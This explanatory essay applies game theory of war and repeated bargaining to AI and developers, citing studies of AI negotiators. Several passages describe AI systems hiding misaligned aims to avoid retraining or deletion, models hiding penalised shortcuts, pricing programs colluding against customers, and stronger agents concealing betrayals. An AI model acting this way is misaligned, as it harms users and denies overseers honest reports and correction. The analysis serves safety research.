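Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two countries dividing $100. Either can start a war, which takes $20 from each and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each side, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Such splits always exist if the sides can divide the prize finely and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

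This holds however unequal the sides are, but a weak side may get very little. If A has a 95 per cent chance of winning and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the prize, B would be better off accepting nothing than fighting.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational countries fight. The first is private information, together with an incentive to misrepresent it. If each country in the example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by telling each other the truth, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how good its relatively untested army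 was, but the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them, and explaining the war plan could have ruined the plan.

A goal model solves only part of this problem, because it can show how much a country is willing to lose for Korea but not how well its army fights.

### The commitment problem

The second reason is that the sides can't commit to an agreement, and here Fearon assumes that they understand each other's motives perfectly. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

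Shifting power creates a less obvious version. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. In each period A proposes a division, and B accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 2. A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period and a 70 per cent chance in any later one.

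- If B fights now, it gets 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 on average.
- If B waits, war will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to it. A will then offer B just enough to prevent a war, which is 0.1 per period. Even if A gives B the whole prize today, B gets only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

So B attacks, and A gets 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. A permanent split of 70 to 30 in B's favour would have given them 7 and 3. A would gladly promise this, but both know that A will demand more once it is stronger. Writing δ for the weight of the next period, and p₁ and p₂ for A's chances now and later, Fearon's condition for such a war is

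δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Here the left side is 0.33 and the right side 0.02.

B attacks because it correctly predicts what A will do. B may expect A only to impose peace terms that are worse for B later, not to attack. Modeling A's goals better would therefore not prevent this war, but A might prevent it by giving up some of its future strength.

Developers who expect an AI system to outgrow their control are in B's position. They have a reason to restrict it or shut it down now, even if they know its aims are modest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as the greater danger. Powell (2006) argues that prizes nobody can divide are also a commitment problem, not a third cause of war. Two sides could toss a coin for such a prize, but the loser might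 then fight anyway.

### When repetition keeps the stronger side honest

If betrayal doesn't destroy the weaker side, the prospect of future dealings may restrain the stronger one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let δ now be the stronger side's discount factor, and let v be the payoff per round that the weaker side can hold it to after a betrayal. The stronger side then compares

- keeping faith forever: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
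- betraying now: T + δv + δ²v + … = T + δv/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ, keeping faith is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δv, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − v).

With T = 5 and R = 3, this gives the following thresholds:

| Payoff v after a betrayal | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | none |

Equal players can hold each other to a payoff of 1 per round by defecting. A stronger agent may have other partners or be able to do the work itself, so it may still get a higher payoff, v, after the weaker side stops cooperating. If the stronger agent is patient, even this weaker punishment can deter it from breaking an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps the agreement as long as v is below about 2.98. Once v reaches 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, the stronger agent does at least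 as well without its partner's cooperation, and no amount of patience gives it a reason to keep the agreement.

The weaker side's safety therefore depends on what it can withhold. A receiver with the ℵ mechanism could deter a cleverer sender because it could veto money the sender wanted. Even then, the terms may be bad for the weaker side, as Press and Dyson's extortion strategies show.

If v is rising, cooperation may break down early. Suppose both sides know that v will reach 3 in a year. At that point the stronger side will have no reason to keep the agreement, so the weaker side will stop cooperating too. In the last round before that date, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. If neither side knows the date, cooperation can last longer.

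### Sparing the weak for fear of the strong

Some people who write about AI hope that a strong agent would treat weak ones well even if they couldn't punish it. The strong agent may one day meet a stronger one, perhaps from another civilisation, and that agent may treat it the way it treated weaker agents, so sparing them would be a precaution.

An AI might give up little by sparing humanity to improve its chances with a stronger agent. Suppose that leaving humanity alone takes 1 per cent of the AI's resources, that it sees a 10 per cent chance of meeting a stronger agent, and that it could lose everything if they meet. Sparing humanity is then worthwhile if a good record raises the AI's chance of being shown mercy by more than 10 percentage points.

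This argument makes good use of unequal modelling ability. Humans may be unable to read the AI, but a stronger, unfamiliar agent probably could, or could at least find out what happened to the humans. Enforcement would come from that agent, which can read the AI most easily.

It is hard to explain why the stranger would enforce the rule unless it too feared somebody stronger. If every agent knew its rank, the strongest would have no reason to spare anybody. The second strongest would expect no mercy whatever it did, so it would have no reason to spare the third, and so on down to us. Uncertainty about rank blocks this reasoning, but only for agents that take the possibility of a superior seriously, and an AI that had searched a large region of space and found nobody might not.

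The stranger might instead reward agents that grew as fast as possible, because they would be more useful allies, or take whatever it wanted. Restraint offers no protection unless the stranger is more likely to spare merciful agents than to do either of these. The argument gives an uncertain agent some reason for restraint, particularly when restraint takes few resources, but that reason is hard to quantify and unwise to rely on.

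### Whether capable agents would find a way

Fearon showed that bargains better than war nearly always exist. Clifton and co-authors asked what could still lead very capable agents to fight. They considered hidden information, the inability to commit, incompatible demands, and agents that want conflict. Suppose each country in the $100 example cares more about making the other lose a dollar than about gaining one itself. The waste of war then appeals to them, and no split is better for both than war, even if each knows the other's goals perfectly.

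Clifton and co-authors also pointed out that AI systems might become able to fight before they could safely make binding agreements. Early in a race, letting a rival inspect a system could expose its weaknesses, so the tools that make peace possible might arrive late. Capable agents could fail to cooperate under these conditions, but Clifton and co-authors did not estimate how likely each condition is.

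Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed *conditional disclosure* as a remedy for hidden information. Each party acts through a program that the other can read, and the program reveals private facts only if the other party's program is bound to use them in an agreed way. Japan, for example, could have shown Russia its war plan on condition that Russia's program used it only to calculate a fair division of territory. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such programs can reach outcomes that no alternative would improve for both parties, without needing a mediator.

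This method overcomes agents' reluctance to share secrets that an opponent could exploit. But it solves the information problem only if the commitment problem is already solved. The shared facts must also be verifiable, or a program could report invented ones. An agent that can't check a stronger partner's program can't use the method, unless the partner acts through a simpler program that the agent can check.

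### Agents trained on a world that stands still

In their position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on anyone breaking a promise. They imagine three AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner. This could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted and everyone knew every system's goal.

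Trivedi and colleagues define *cooperation* as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. They argue that training on a static world doesn't prepare a system to take part in this process. They also argue that a superintelligence couldn't make up for this by predicting how others will react to it, because its own deployment creates situations with no precedent, people respond to being predicted, and the possible combinations of responses are too numerous to calculate. Even a correct prediction wouldn't make the system's decisions legitimate to people who had no say in them, and arrangements that people reject tend to break down.

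The first part of this answer is inconclusive. Reflective oracles show that predictions can in principle account for their own effects, and a very capable system might manage a useful approximation. The argument from legitimacy depends on people being able to resist. Trivedi and colleagues themselves observe that AI systems can change within days while institutions take months or years. A system that moved fast enough might finish exploiting a pattern before anybody adapted, so the harm to itself would come late or not at all, which corresponds to a high v in the repeated game.

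Trivedi and colleagues have a stronger reply to another objection, that competition will weed out uncooperative systems, as evolution and markets sometimes do. Selection favours cooperation only when partners meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can punish cheats before the damage builds up. AI systems often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain one or release it under another name. Trivedi and colleagues also cite pricing programs that cooperated with each other at their customers' expense, learning to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to.

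### Punishing an agent for revealing its aims

Cano's *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment* (2026) considers an AI whose aims differ from those its developers reward. If the developers retrain or delete any system that reveals such aims, an AI that can foresee this is better off behaving well and keeping its aims hidden. Harsher tests then give it more reason to learn how to pass tests. Cano's *Cooperative Safety Hypothesis* holds that alignment is more stable when a system loses less by being honest than it would gain by concealment. In practice, developers might treat an admission as a success of transparency and respond with temporary restrictions and further testing.

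Suppose successful concealment is worth 1 to the system and discovery is worth 0. If the developers discover a concealed aim with probability q, concealment is worth 1 − q on average, so honesty must leave the system with more than that. If they would catch it 30 per cent of the time, they have to let an honest system keep more than 70 per cent of what it could have gained by hiding its aim. If they would catch it 95 per cent of the time, just over 5 per cent is enough. Better detection therefore reduces the leniency needed, while relying on leniency alone could require the developers to concede a great deal. If the aim is dangerous, even a small share may be too much to offer.

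Cano presents no experiments and accepts that current systems may lack the stable strategic aims on which the argument depends. In Google's training run, penalising shortcuts that the model openly discussed made unmentioned ones more common. That fits the prediction, but a model can learn to leave out penalised words without having any aim to protect.

The proposal also has a commitment problem. An AI that confesses has to trust its developers not to delete it afterwards, and they have to trust it to respect its limits once it is more capable. Forethought warned that people may struggle to make their promise credible. The AI's promise may not be believable either, even if both sides are sincere today, for the reason Fearon gave.

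### Unequal AI agents at the bargaining table

Experiments with AI negotiators can show who gains when one side is stronger. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude models traded belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend and could not consult its owner. In the market whose deals were real, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

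The researchers also ran three markets only for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. People with Opus made about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

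Capability mattered less when the agents came from different companies. For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 per cent of the time, the middle class 0.6 per cent, and the strongest never. But the stronger model did not reliably get the larger share. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as buyer lowered the buyer's share only from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's strongest kept 48 per cent.

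The instructions mattered more than any of this. How patient each side was told to be, which an owner can change with one sentence, accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in shares.

Neither experiment shows that the winners understood their opponents better. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such understanding helps by telling some agents what the other side wanted. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. Informed agents identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning. Yet when only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither was. The seller gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Final terms depended much more on the first price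 anyone mentioned than on what the two sides valued.

Other models also wasted bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some agents a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, and others a poor alternative and a deadline. The agents largely ignored the difference, and tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position. This may be because developers had trained them to be agreeable. If so, their restraint came from training, which a developer could change, rather than from recognizing that cooperation would benefit them.

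In Anthropic's trial, the people who lost out didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, and Opus broke no promises. But unnoticed losses matter when agents deal with each other repeatedly, because people can't punish a betrayal they don't notice.

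Suppose the weaker side notices each betrayal with probability q, and otherwise carries on cooperating. The stronger side then keeps faith only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − v)).

With v = 1, the threshold is 0.5 if the weaker side notices every betrayal, 0.67 if it notices half of them, and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. A stronger agent that also hides its actions better therefore weakens its partner's threat by both raising v and lowering q.
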